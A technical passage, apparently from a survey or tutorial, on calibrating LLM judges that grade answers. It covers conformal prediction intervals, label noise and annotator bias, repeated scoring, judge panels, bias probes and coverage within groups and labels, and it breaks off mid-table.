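Averaging alone could hardly explain the difference. If all of the width on the 14 tasks came from independent rater noise, averaging three labels per answer would divide it by √3, from 3.05 to about 1.76. Reducing it by a factor of 4.5 would take about 20 labels per answer. Label noise could explain the rest only if single ratings of captions were much less noisy than single ratings on the 14 tasks, which would itself be a difference between the tasks.

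Many of the captions were also easy to judge. LLaVA-Critic matched the label on 99.6% of captions labelled 1, but on no more than 64.2% for any other label. To reach its overall accuracy of 80.9%, at least 47% of the captions must be labelled 1, compared with 11% of answers on the 14 tasks.

Clean labels do not guarantee narrow intervals. On 924 Polaris captions, Phi-4's correlation with the labels was 0.128 and its intervals were 3.60 points wide, compared with 3.13 on the 14 tasks. Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap between the judges to LLaVA-Critic's training as an evaluator.

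A cleaner test would keep the captions and the judge fixed and calibrate twice, first on one randomly chosen annotator's scores and then on the annotators' average scores. Any difference in interval width would then come from the labels.

### One annotator against the average of three

The human baseline of Sheng and colleagues comes closer to such a test, because it measures how well one of a summary's three ratings predicts the average of all three. On the dialogue summaries of DialSumm, the human intervals were 2.00 to 2.67 points wide, depending on the criterion, while Qwen's recalibrated intervals were 1.14 to 1.65 points wide. The human intervals covered 95% to 97% of the labels, and Qwen's covered 87% to 92%.

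The chosen rating is part of the average, which makes the person look more accurate. If the rating is r and the other two average a, the panel average is (r + 2a)/3, which is two thirds as far from r as a is. An interval for the average of the other two raters would be 1.5 times as wide. For coherence on SummEval, it would grow from 2 points to 3.

The judges' intervals would also widen, because an average of two ratings is noisier than an average of three, but they would widen less. This flaw favours the human rater, while comparing recalibrated judges with raw human ratings favours the judge, and the published widths do not show which effect is larger.

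### One person's label or the panel's average

An interval for the panel's average can be much narrower than one for a single rater's label, so a report should state which it gives. With the judge error of 0.5 and rater noise of 0.8 used above, a 90% interval for the average of three raters contains a single rater's label only about 76% of the time. A 90% interval for a single rater's label contains the average of three about 98% of the time, but it is 0.86 points wider.

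Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, found a shortfall of this kind in the diagnosis of skin conditions, where dermatologists often disagree. They calibrated prediction sets to cover the experts' combined verdict 72% of the time, but the sets' coverage of individual experts' opinions was, on average, 10 percentage points below that target. Collecting more opinions would not necessarily have helped, because some cases are ambiguous and experts continue to disagree about them.

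To fix this, they keep the disagreement in the calibration set by drawing each item's labels at random in proportion to the experts' opinions. If two out of three raters gave an essay a 4 and one gave it a 3, a third of the draws are 3s. The resulting intervals apply to the opinion of an expert drawn in the same way.

The right target for the interval depends on the use. If one teacher will grade a student's essay, the interval should contain that teacher's likely mark. If a developer wants to know how good a summary is, the average of a panel is the better target, because disagreement among individual raters is then just noise.

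### Correcting for label noise

The noise in human labels cannot be measured directly when each item has only one label. It is usually enough to have a second person label a random subset of the items without seeing the first labels. If both raters are equally noisy, half the average squared difference between their labels estimates the noise variance. With 200 items labelled twice and normally distributed noise, the standard error of that estimate is about 10% of its value.

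With repeated labels, the evaluator can also make a fairer table of errors by quality, grouping items by the first person's label but measuring the judge's error against the second person's. In the opening example, items with a first label of 1 all have a true quality of 2, so their second labels average 2 and the faultless judge's apparent error disappears. If a judge really does compress the scale, the pattern remains, but its slope is multiplied by R. Dividing by R recovers the original slope. This is the simplest errors-in-variables correction, used in regression when the explanatory variable contains noise.

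The 14-task benchmark has only one label per answer, so its R is unknown. But all the judges are compared with the same labels, so independent label noise would flatten each judge's slope by the same factor. Phi-4's average score rises by 0.26 points for each one-point increase in the label, while Gemini's rises by 0.58. Such noise cannot explain that difference, so Phi-4 compresses the scale more than Gemini does, even if the exact amount of compression is uncertain.

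The proportional reduction in mean squared error, an accuracy measure used in school testing, includes this correction. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the judge's mean squared error against estimated true scores to the variance of those true scores. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends the measure because it allows for human error, and notes that it needs more than one human score.

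For pass-or-fail verdicts, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover a judge's error rates when the human error rates are known. Suppose half of all answers are correct, people misjudge 10% of each kind, and the judge is always right. Of all the answers, 45% get a pass from both and 5% get a pass from the judge alone. The judge then seems to pass 10% of the answers it should reject. Let c be the share of all answers that are correct and that the judge passes, and w the share that are wrong and that it passes. Then

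0.9c + 0.1w = 0.45 and 0.1c + 0.9w = 0.05,

which gives c = 0.5 and w = 0, so the judge makes no mistakes. The calculation assumes that the judge and the rater err independently once the true answer is fixed. If the same fluent but false answers mislead both, it makes the judge look better than it is.

Cohen and colleagues correct the interval itself:

1. Start with the q obtained from the noisy labels, which is too large.
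2. From the calibration data, estimate how often the intervals would contain each possible value, separately for each noisy label.
3. Reverse the blurring that the noise has caused in these estimates, a calculation called deconvolution, to find how often the intervals contain the true label.
4. Lower q slightly and repeat, stopping at the smallest q that still reaches the target.

In the X-ray tests, this cut the average widths from 0.95 to 0.67 and from 0.94 to 0.74, close to the 0.58 and 0.66 obtained with clean labels. Coverage of the true age was between 90% and 91%. The method requires knowing the size of the noise. When Cohen and colleagues overstated the noise's standard deviation by a quarter, coverage for chest X-rays fell to 88.5%.

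Applying this to judges is harder. The method assumes that noise has the same distribution at every true label, but on a scale from 1 to 5 a rater can only err downwards on an answer that deserves a 5. It also assumes that noise does not depend on the item given the true label, but raters may disagree more about long essays than short ones. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) makes the second assumption too and acknowledges that label errors can depend on the input. The corrected interval is meant to contain the true label, so it will contain a single rater's label less often than its stated coverage.

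Some patterns of error are hard to attribute to label noise. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* argues that noise should produce errors both above and below the label, concentrated on items where the raters disagree. On ELLIPSE, a collection of English learners' essays, a judge called Jev Choice scored below the label in 99.5% of its errors. When the same judge rated the factual accuracy of long answers, it matched the label in 46% of the 95 cases where the raters disagreed, but in only 17% of the 23 where they agreed. The second group is small, but noise would produce the opposite difference.

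### Biased annotators

Averaging more labels reduces noise but not a bias the raters share. If every rater marks essays in a certain dialect one point too low, their labels agree closely, so repeated labelling shows little noise. Conformal prediction then treats the low scores as correct. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) describes coverage of the annotators' combined opinion as the best any method can guarantee, because the true label distribution is unknown.

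The effect of the bias on the interval depends on the judge's output. If that output differs for the dialect essays, for example because the judge has the same prejudice, recalibration learns to predict the low marks, and the intervals for those essays are narrow but about a point too low. If the judge is fair and its output does not reveal the dialect, the raters' bias looks like overscoring by the judge. With a single q, this can widen the interval for every essay, including those the raters marked fairly. Sheng and colleagues warn that biased annotations could give some linguistic styles both unfairly low scores and wide intervals, and Kumar and colleagues state that conformal prediction cannot correct systematic annotator bias.

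Biased labels can also make intervals miss the truth more often than intended. In simulations by Einbinder and colleagues, when the predictive model was trained on labels with noise that only raised them, the intervals shifted upwards and coverage of the true values fell below the 90% target. Coverage did not fall below the target when the model was trained on clean labels and only the calibration labels were biased.

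Labels that shrink towards the average also caused under-coverage, because they made the intervals too narrow. Human raters who avoid 1s and 5s would have a similar effect. The intervals would contain the raters' cautious labels at the target rate but miss the true quality of very good and very bad answers more often. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves for classification that label errors can raise or lower coverage of the true label, depending on how they change the distribution of the nonconformity scores.

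## Separating bias from noise in a grader

A user can split a judge's errors into a part that recurs and a part that changes from run to run by having the judge score the same answers several times. One score per answer is not enough to separate the two.

### Repeated scoring

The error on any one run is a sum:

error = recurring part + run-to-run part.

A judge's error on an answer has a recurring part, which is the average error over infinitely many runs, and a run-to-run part, which is each run's deviation from that average. Averaging R independent runs divides the standard deviation of the run-to-run part by √R and leaves the recurring part unchanged. Error is measured against a human label that stays the same on every run, so label noise counts towards the recurring part.

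In this invented example, a judge scores six answers four times each:

| Human label | Four scores | Average error | Variance of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | +1.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 4, 3 | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 3, 2 | −1.0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4, 4, 5, 3 | −1.0 | 0.67 |

1. The average of the last column estimates the variance of the run-to-run part, here 0.44.
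2. The average errors have a variance of 1.10 across the six answers.
3. Some of that 1.10 is noise, because an average of four runs still contains a quarter of the run-to-run variance. Subtracting 0.44/4 = 0.11 leaves 0.99 for the recurring part.

The six average errors sum to zero, so this judge has no offset, but about 69% of the error variance on a single run comes from errors that repeat on every run. Averaging four runs lowers the standard deviation of the error from 1.20 to 1.05, and more runs cannot lower it below 0.99. If the errors are normally distributed, repeated scoring can therefore narrow this judge's prediction intervals by at most 17%.

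Six answers are far too few for real use. A user who can collect 400 scores and has enough labels should usually grade 200 answers twice rather than 100 answers four times, because the recurring part of the error varies between answers. Half the average squared difference between each answer's two scores estimates the run-to-run variance.

Most services let users reduce the randomness in a model's output. Repeated scores then agree more often, but the judge still makes errors. An error that used to vary between runs now recurs on every run, so it becomes part of the bias.

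Some judges can also decline to score an answer, and the answers they leave unscored are not a random sample. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran each of four graders twice on factual answers. "Cannot judge" was among the least repeatable verdicts, and 79% to 89% of the answers that received it were correct. Dropping these answers would leave too few correct ones in a calibration set.

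### Which answers carry the recurring error

Feng and colleagues also examined how a grader's errors affect a decision. An AI system can state how confident it is in an answer, and developers choose between rules for adjusting that confidence. They usually keep the rule with the lowest Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a grader's scores replace the human labels, the difference in Brier score between rules A and B shifts by exactly

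−2 × the average of (A's confidence − B's confidence) × (grader's score − human label).

An error has no effect on answers where the two rules agree. Errors with the same sign add up if they fall on answers where the same rule has the lower confidence.

Software that looks for an exact match with a reference answer has no run-to-run noise, but it can still be biased. On 141 answers, it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The selected rules had a Brier score 0.239 better than the unadjusted confidence when measured against the software's labels, but 0.103 worse when measured against human labels. On 144 new answers, the rules' score against human labels was only 0.017 worse, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero.

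For language-model judges, the team estimated the recurring part of the error from four runs. They compared six pairs of rules on eight sets of answers, for 48 comparisons. With a judge that scored on five levels, recurring errors shifted the result away from the human preference in 29 comparisons when the model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and in 21 when it was MiniMax M3.1 Flash. A shift can be too small to change which rule is chosen, so these are not counts of reversals. On the pooled answers, every language-model judge led to the same choice of rule as the human labels.

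If recurring errors pushed in random directions, they would oppose the human preference in about 24 of 48 comparisons, so counts of 29 and 21 are unremarkable. The sets of answers also overlap, so a formal test isn't possible. A different judge only picked a category of error, which a fixed table converted into a score. Its recurring errors opposed the human preference in just 4 comparisons with either model.

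The team used a permutation test to check whether it mattered which answers had the errors. They shuffled the judge's scores among answers that had the same human label and came from the same data set and AI system. This keeps every error but moves it to another answer. On one set of 20 answers, the five-level DeepSeek judge chose the wrong rule in every run, but in only 8.2% of the shuffles. The wrong choice therefore depended on which answers had the errors, not just on the size of the errors.

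Shuffling can detect structured error in a calibration set. Suppose a judge's signed errors average +0.4 on long answers and −0.4 on short ones. The user shuffles the errors among all the answers many times and counts how often the two groups' averages differ by 0.8 or more. If that almost never happens, the error very probably depends on length or on something that goes with length.

### Panels of judges

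Repeated runs of one model do not show how much the scores would change with another model. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm, in which a model fills in a fixed form and a program computes a score from 0 to 1. Scores from two runs of the same model differed by 0.014 on average, while scores from two different models differed by 0.033.

*CyclicJudge* separates these sources of variation for a benchmark average. Suppose an AI system gives m answers to each of n questions, and K judges, drawn from a pool of T, score every answer. The variance of the average score is then

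σ²(question)/n + σ²(answer)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + (σ²(judge)/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1).

The first three terms shrink as the number of questions grows. The last contains the judges' offsets, and only more judges can reduce it. With the paper's estimates for one system, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, with one answer per question and a pool of five judges, the formula gives:

| Judges used | 1 | 2 | 5 |
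|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from questions, answers and residual | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Variance from judge offsets | 0.947 | 0.355 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the average score | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The offsets vanish with all five judges because the formula measures them relative to the panel's average. If all five judges were a point too generous, the panel average would be a point too high, and nothing in the table would change.

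Bias that judges share also limits how much a panel can reduce the error in a single answer's grade. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of K judges has an error variance of σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.36, the standard deviation falls from 1 with one judge to 0.70 with five and 0.63 with twenty, and it cannot fall below 0.60 however many judges are added.

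Feng and colleagues found a clear case of shared bias in 26 answers that were factually correct but missing from the reference lists. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. More judges with the same incomplete references would have repeated the mistake.

*CyclicJudge* mainly proposes rotating the judges, so that each answer needs only one judge but every judge scores equally often. The judges' offsets then cancel in the benchmark average. With five judge calls per question, the top-ranked system differed from the full panel's in 20% of trials with rotation and 51% with a single judge.

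Rotation does not help with single answers, because each score still contains the offset of the judge that gave it. If the user pools all the errors to set one q, the differences between judges widen every interval. Fitting a separate correction for each judge avoids this.

In this study each judge scored each answer only once, so the residual mixes run-to-run noise with structured error, such as a judge's harshness towards one kind of question. Averaging over more questions reduces both, but averaging repeated runs on a single answer reduces only the noise.

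### Combining judges' intervals

Recalibration removes most of the difference in severity between judges. In Sheng and colleagues' study, the three judges had raw mean squared errors of 2.84, 3.91 and 4.48 for fluency on SummEval, but their R2CCP intervals were nearly the same width, at 0.89, 0.92 and 0.95 points. After recalibration, a panel can narrow the intervals only if its members supply different information about the answers.

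More information can make fitting harder, which is why Kumar and colleagues got wider intervals from three judges' log-probabilities than from Gemini's alone. With a few hundred labels, a user may do better by averaging the judges' corrected scores, because this requires estimating far fewer quantities.

Liu combines finished intervals instead:

1. Build a conformal interval from each judge.
2. Average the lower ends and the upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have agreed with the others in the past.
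3. On a separate set of labelled answers, measure how far each label lies outside the averaged interval, with negative values for labels inside it. Take the 90% quantile of these distances and move both ends outward by that amount.

The last step guarantees at least 90% coverage if the weights do not depend on the labels it uses. The weighting itself is questionable because it favors judges that agree with each other. Judges that share a bias agree, so they get more weight, and a judge without the bias gets less.

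The reported results do not show an advantage for the consensus over single judges. The consensus R2CCP interval for fluency was 0.92 points wide, the same as the average of the three single-judge widths. On e-SNLI, a dataset of written reasoning, CHR (another conformal method) covered 72.2%, 72.0% and 69.7% of labels with the single judges and 71.4% with the consensus. With about 20 answers for the last step, average coverage should have been at least 90%.

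The consensus figures are all close to plain averages of the single-judge results, which suggests that the widening step had little or no effect on them. The single-judge figures are also identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, although Liu describes calibrating on 40% of the data instead of half. The method may still work as described, but this table is not evidence that it does.

### Regression models of grader effects

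A regression model can estimate several kinds of bias at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use one designed for ordered scores. Each answer has a value φ on a hidden continuous scale, and cutpoints divide that scale into the possible scores. For a cutpoint c between scores 4 and 5,

log-odds of a score of 4 or less = c − φ.

The simplest model sets φ to an overall average plus a term for the grader and a term for the AI system that wrote the answer. The grader term measures how severely the judge grades compared with the human, after adjusting for differences in the quality of the systems' answers. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term.

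A judge whose φ is lower than the human's by a constant amount is equally severe on every answer in the model, but its errors in points can still depend on the answer's quality. Suppose the human has a 50% chance of giving an answer a 5. A judge whose φ is lower by 1 has a 27% chance. If the human's chance is 95%, the judge's is still 87%.

Structured error appears in the interaction terms, which let a grader's severity differ between groups of answers. An interaction between grader and AI system can show that a judge favours its own model's answers, and one between grader and question can show that it is harsh on one topic. An interaction between grader and answer length can show length bias. Human raters may also score longer answers higher because those answers are more complete, so only the difference between the judge's length effect and the human raters' length effect counts as bias.

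When there are many graders, a hierarchical model treats each one as a draw from a group, either human or automated. This moves the estimates for graders with few scores towards their group's average and makes those estimates less erratic.

Dubois and colleagues also use the model to explain low agreement between graders. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In their example, alpha was below zero. They then removed each grader's main effect from φ, simulated new scores and recalculated alpha. It rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in severity, which a correction can remove. If alpha had stayed low, the cause could have been interactions or noise, and they would have needed repeated scores to tell which.

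All the data in the paper are simulated, with the effects built in. The examples show that the model can recover such effects, but not how large they are in real judges.

### Judges with a shared rubric

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) measured how much real judges differ when all have a scoring standard. Two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times, using the official answer and marking criteria where these existed. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the score variance, while differences in judges' average severity explained 0.2%. Most of the remaining 4.3% was interaction, meaning that judges differed on particular answers.

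The structured disagreement was therefore about 20 times as large as the offsets. The judges' average scores all lay within 0.012 of the panel mean on a 0-to-1 scale, so comparing only those averages would have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

Repeated grades were identical 73% of the time. Neither this nor the 0.2% figure shows that the judges were accurate, because no human marked the answers and all six judges could share a bias. When Lin checked the ends of the scale, blank answer sheets always scored 0 and the official answers averaged 0.990, so any large shared bias would have to affect the answers in between.

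A further test, on twelve of the questions, did reveal a shift shared by the judges. Removing the marking criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference to reliability. When Lin removed the official answer as well, scores rose by 0.074 on average, and the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variance that reflects the answers rather than the judges, fell from 0.888 to 0.628. Averaging the judges' scores would not have removed the rise, because it was common to the panel.

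### Controlled changes to the answer or the prompt

A user can also look for bias without human labels by changing something that should not affect the score. The judge grades the original and the changed version, and any consistent difference is an effect of the change. If the judge scores each version R times and run-to-run noise has variance σ², the noise adds 2σ²/R to the average squared difference. For example, if single scores of the two versions differ by a root mean square of 0.6 points and σ is 0.3, the root mean square effect of the change is √(0.36 − 0.18), or about 0.42 points.

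Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measured both noise and bias. To measure noise, they ran four judges five times on the same material. To measure bias, they had a language model reformat answers without changing their meaning. The judges were generally quite sensitive to formatting, though to very different degrees.

To limit the effect, Feuer and colleagues shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise, until reformatting is unlikely to shift them by more than a chosen amount. This is a poor remedy for prediction intervals, because recalibration would undo the shrinking and the added noise widens the intervals.

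Order matters when a judge compares two answers. If an answer wins 70% of runs when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its average is 60% and the order effect is 10 points in each direction. Shuffling the order between runs, as Yagubyan did, makes this bias look like noise unless the user records the order. Separating the effect of prompt wording from noise likewise requires recording which wording was used and running each one several times.

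A preference for length is harder to test because longer answers often contain more. In Lin's data, longer answers to the same question scored higher, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. Yet one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's, and the two models' average scores were nearly equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. Lin concludes that longer answers to the same question scored higher because they were more complete. That is plausible, but the two models may also have differed in quality, which could hide a preference for length. A cleaner test would lengthen the same answers without adding content.

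Some changes to the input should lower a judge's performance. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) corrupted GPT-5 mini's input in steps, repeated each step five times and tested whether accuracy fell. It fell significantly on all four text data sets but on only 49 of 138 tabular classification data sets. If accuracy does not fall, the judge may be relying on something other than the evidence, or the data set may be too small to reveal a real decline. This test requires correct labels, which are not needed to test changes that should leave the score the same.

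Random damage to a text can also produce an error with a consistent direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, asked judges whether a text sided with one of two people in a question that might invoke a stereotype, or with neither. Here "bias" means social bias in the text, so a judge that wrongly sees it makes a grading error. The team then added typos to about 30% of the words in 3,822 texts:

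| Judge | From neutral to taking a side | From taking a side to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The share of texts that seemed to Llama to take a side rose by 6.2 percentage points, while for GPT-5.4 it hardly changed. Although the individual typos were random, their effect on Llama's verdicts was systematic. When Ryu and colleagues combined typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation, and redrew the errors four times, Llama made between 253 and 288 changes away from neutral and at most 4 towards it.

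The team did not check whether the original verdicts were right, so the counts measure changes in verdicts rather than mistakes. They still matter for calibration because, if the labelled answers are tidier than the ones the judge will grade, the calibration set will not reflect this error.

### Correcting an average or a single score

Many users want only an average, such as the share of a system's answers that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct that share with two rates estimated from human labels. The sensitivity q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and the specificity q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the judge passes a share p of all answers, then

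corrected share = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, and the judge passes 60% of the answers. The corrected share is 0.3/0.6 = 50%. Of 100 answers, the judge passes 45 of the 50 correct ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The correction fixes the average, but a quarter of the passed answers are still wrong, and the formula cannot be used to identify them.

A simpler correction subtracts the mean signed error, and it also works on a scale from 1 to 5. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.2, then 200 labelled answers determine the mean error to within about 0.17, and the corrected average of a very large set of scores is accurate to within the same margin. Errors on single answers still have a standard deviation of 1.2 after the correction.

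Subtracting the mean error can fail when the new answers differ in quality from the labelled ones. If 75% of the answers in the calibration set are correct, the same judge passes exactly 75%, because its two kinds of error cancel. The mean error is then zero, so subtracting it leaves the 60% pass rate on the new answers unchanged. Lee and colleagues' formula still gives 50%, because it uses only the separate error rates for correct and wrong answers.

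Correcting individual scores has the same weakness. In that calibration set, 90% of the answers the judge passes are correct, but in the new set only 75% are. A user who trusts the two error rates can recompute this percentage from the corrected share. This works only if the error rates are the same in both sets, and they would differ if the new set contained more of the fluent but false answers that fool the judge.

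This robustness makes the estimate less precise. With 100 labels of each kind and unlimited judge scores, the formula estimates the 50% to within about ±9 percentage points. Labelling 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would give ±7 points. Subtracting the mean error would give ±6 if the labelled answers come from the same pool. When q₀ and q₁ are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the formula to be more precise than human labels alone. None of the seven judges the team tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, met the corresponding condition, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

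### A calibration procedure

For intervals on single answers, the checks fit together in this order:

1. **Fix the grading process.** Choose the judge, the prompt, the rubric and the number of runs to average, and decide what happens when the judge gives no score. Supply official answers if they exist.
2. **Test it without labels.** Score about 200 answers twice to estimate run-to-run noise. Reformat, lengthen or reorder some of them, and reword the prompt, to find out what the judge reacts to. Change the process now if necessary, since later changes make the labels' errors out of date.
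3. **Collect labels.** Draw answers at random from those the judge will grade, including untidy ones. Have a second person independently label a random subset, which gives an estimate of label noise.
4. **Split the labelled answers** at random into one part for fitting and another for setting q.
5. **Estimate the errors on the fitting part.** Start with the mean signed error and the variance. Subtract run-to-run noise and label noise from the variance to get the structured error. Then use a regression or a shuffle to check whether the error varies with task, length or source.
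6. **Fit the correction.** Include the features that matter, provided that they will also be known for new answers.
7. **Set q on the other part**, after scoring and correcting those answers exactly as the judge's user will treat new ones.
8. **Keep labelling** a small random sample of new answers. If their mean error or coverage drifts, or the provider updates the model, repeat the procedure.

The variances from step 5 show where effort would pay off. Suppose the total is 1.44, of which 0.30 is run-to-run noise, 0.50 is label noise and 0.64 is structured error. If the errors are normal and independent, the options are:

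| After removing the offset | Error variance | Width at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.44 | 3.95 |
| Average four runs | 1.22 | 3.63 |
| Remove half the structured error | 1.12 | 3.48 |
| Both | 0.90 | 3.11 |
| Faultless judge | 0.50 | 2.33 |

Averaging four runs quadruples the compute needed for every future grade, while a fitted correction adds almost none once the labels exist. With these figures, looking for features that predict the error is a better first step than adding runs.

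## Why average coverage hides the worst-judged items

A single q gives every answer an interval of the same half-width. In the earlier example, the judge has noise of σ = 0.5 and overscores 20% of answers by 2 points, so a 90% target requires a half-width of 2.0. That is four standard deviations for the well-judged answers, so the interval covers nearly all their labels, but it covers only half the labels of the overscored answers. Average coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, which meets the target, so an evaluator who checks only the average won't notice the low coverage on overscored answers.

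Published guarantees for judges are mostly averages of this kind. Liu's theorem for combined intervals is one example. Gupta and Kumar caution that hard documents may get smaller prediction sets than they should.

### Coverage by human label

Kumar and colleagues measured LLaVA-Critic's coverage separately for each human label. The R2CCP intervals reached 90% overall.

| Human label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
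|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the test half | 334 | 360 | 637 | 880 | 648 |
| Coverage | 53.0% | 86.9% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Average width | 3.14 | 3.18 | 3.09 | 2.99 | 2.92 |
| Coverage after rounding to labels | 88.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Average width after rounding | 3.75 | 3.79 | 3.75 | 3.65 | 3.58 |

Answers labelled 1 make up 12% of the test half but account for almost 60% of the misses. Their intervals are hardly wider than the others, so a user could not pick them out by width.

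Kumar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the judge scoring poor answers too high. The judge gives many poor answers the same output as good ones, and the interval for that output covers most of its labels but excludes the occasional label of 1. Label noise probably adds to the shortfall.

Rounding the ends of each interval to the nearest labels helps a great deal, since about three quarters of the missed 1s were less than a point below the interval. But the rounded intervals for these answers average 3.75 points wide on a scale that spans 4.

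### Coverage by size of error

The same test answers can also be grouped by how far the judge's score was from the label.

| Judge's error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 32.6% | 43.0% | 16.0% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Coverage | 99.8% | 98.7% | 84.3% | 25.4% | 5.7% |
| Average width | 2.98 | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.05 | 2.89 |
| Coverage after rounding to labels | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 91.5% | 43.3% |

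Some fall in coverage is unavoidable for larger errors, because an interval of score ± q covers every error up to q and none beyond it, however good the judge is. The more serious problem is that the intervals for four-point errors were the narrowest of all. A user never sees the error on a new answer, so only a wider interval could give a warning.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the intervals are most useful when the judge is wrong, noting that the rounded intervals contained the label in 97.8% of those cases. However, 68.8% of the rounded intervals covered the entire scale, so they would contain the label whatever it was.

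LLaVA-Critic's largest errors in the published cross-tabulation were four points, and nearly four in five of these were on answers that people labelled 1 and the judge scored 5. The rest were on answers that people labelled 5 and the judge scored 1.

### Catching bad or unsafe answers

These errors do the most harm when a developer uses a judge as a filter. A filter that passes every answer the judge scores 4 or 5 would pass 37% of the answers labelled 1 with LLaVA-Critic as the judge, 47% with Phi-4 and 16.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

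A more cautious filter would send an answer to a person whenever its interval includes the label 1. For LLaVA-Critic, this would catch 53% of the worst answers, which is the coverage at label 1. With rounded intervals it would catch 88.9%, but people would have to review at least 68.8% of all answers, because every interval that covers the whole scale includes 1.

Average coverage is even less informative about rarer failures. If 2% of answers are unsafe, the intervals could miss the labels for all of them and still cover 98% of labels overall. A developer who wants a safety filter therefore needs a separate coverage target for unsafe answers.

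### Separate quantiles for known groups

If the user knows which kinds of answers the judge grades badly, they can calculate a separate q for each kind. They divide the calibration set into groups, for example by task, then sort the errors within each group and apply the usual formula to each list. A new answer gets the q of its group. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction.

In the example with 20% of answers overscored, the well-judged group would get a half-width of 0.82 and the overscored group 2.64. Both would have 90% coverage, and the average half-width would fall from 2.0 to 1.18. Correcting the overscored group's scores would bring its half-width below 2.64.

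The guarantee follows from applying the counting argument for ordinary conformal prediction within one group. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof and illustrates the effect of small groups with survey data, where the smallest group had 32 calibration items and the largest 355. At a 90% target and without ties, average coverage can exceed the target by up to 3 percentage points in the smallest group and 0.3 in the largest. Long-run coverage from a single calibration set can miss the target by more, because it varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 5 points for 32 items and 1.6 for 355.

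Kumar and colleagues tried the method with LLaVA-Critic. They sorted the 14 tasks into three groups by their interval widths in a pilot run, and rounded the interval endpoints to labels.

| Task group | Coverage, one q | Coverage, separate q | Width, one q | Width, separate q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.0% | 97.5% | 3.55 | 2.96 |
| Medium | 99.1% | 98.7% | 3.60 | 3.49 |
| Hard | 96.7% | 98.2% | 3.63 | 3.78 |
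| All | 98.1% | 98.2% | 3.60 | 3.47 |

The easy tasks gained most because their intervals no longer had to be wide enough for the hard ones. Rounding had already raised coverage well above 90% in every group, so the experiment shows that grouping can move width to where it is needed, but not that it can fix a serious shortfall in coverage. Kumar and colleagues do not report coverage by label for these intervals. Bad answers occur in every task, so grouping by task may do little to improve their coverage.

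Mondrian groups also cannot overlap, which is awkward when an answer is both long and about a chart. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes an earlier solution that fits the quantile by regression, with one term per group. An answer's q is the sum of the terms for its groups. The paper's own method builds on this, with tighter coverage and no assumptions about the distribution of the data, so it also works for whole-number scores.

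### Separate quantiles for each label

Nobody knows the human label of a new answer, so it cannot be used to choose a group in the ordinary way. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how to get a guarantee for each label anyway, by testing every candidate label against its own quantile:

1. Divide the calibration set by human label and find a separate q for each label from 1 to 5.
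2. For a new answer, suppose that the label is 1 and compute the nonconformity score.
3. Keep 1 in the set if that value is at most the q for label 1.
4. Do the same for 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Among answers that people would label 1, the set then contains 1 at least 90% of the time, and the same holds for the other labels. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) expresses this as an error probability conditional on the true label. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the method as a special case of the Mondrian method in which the groups depend on the label.

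LLaVA-Critic's cross-tabulation is enough to work out what this would cost if the nonconformity score were the absolute error of the raw score.

| Human label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
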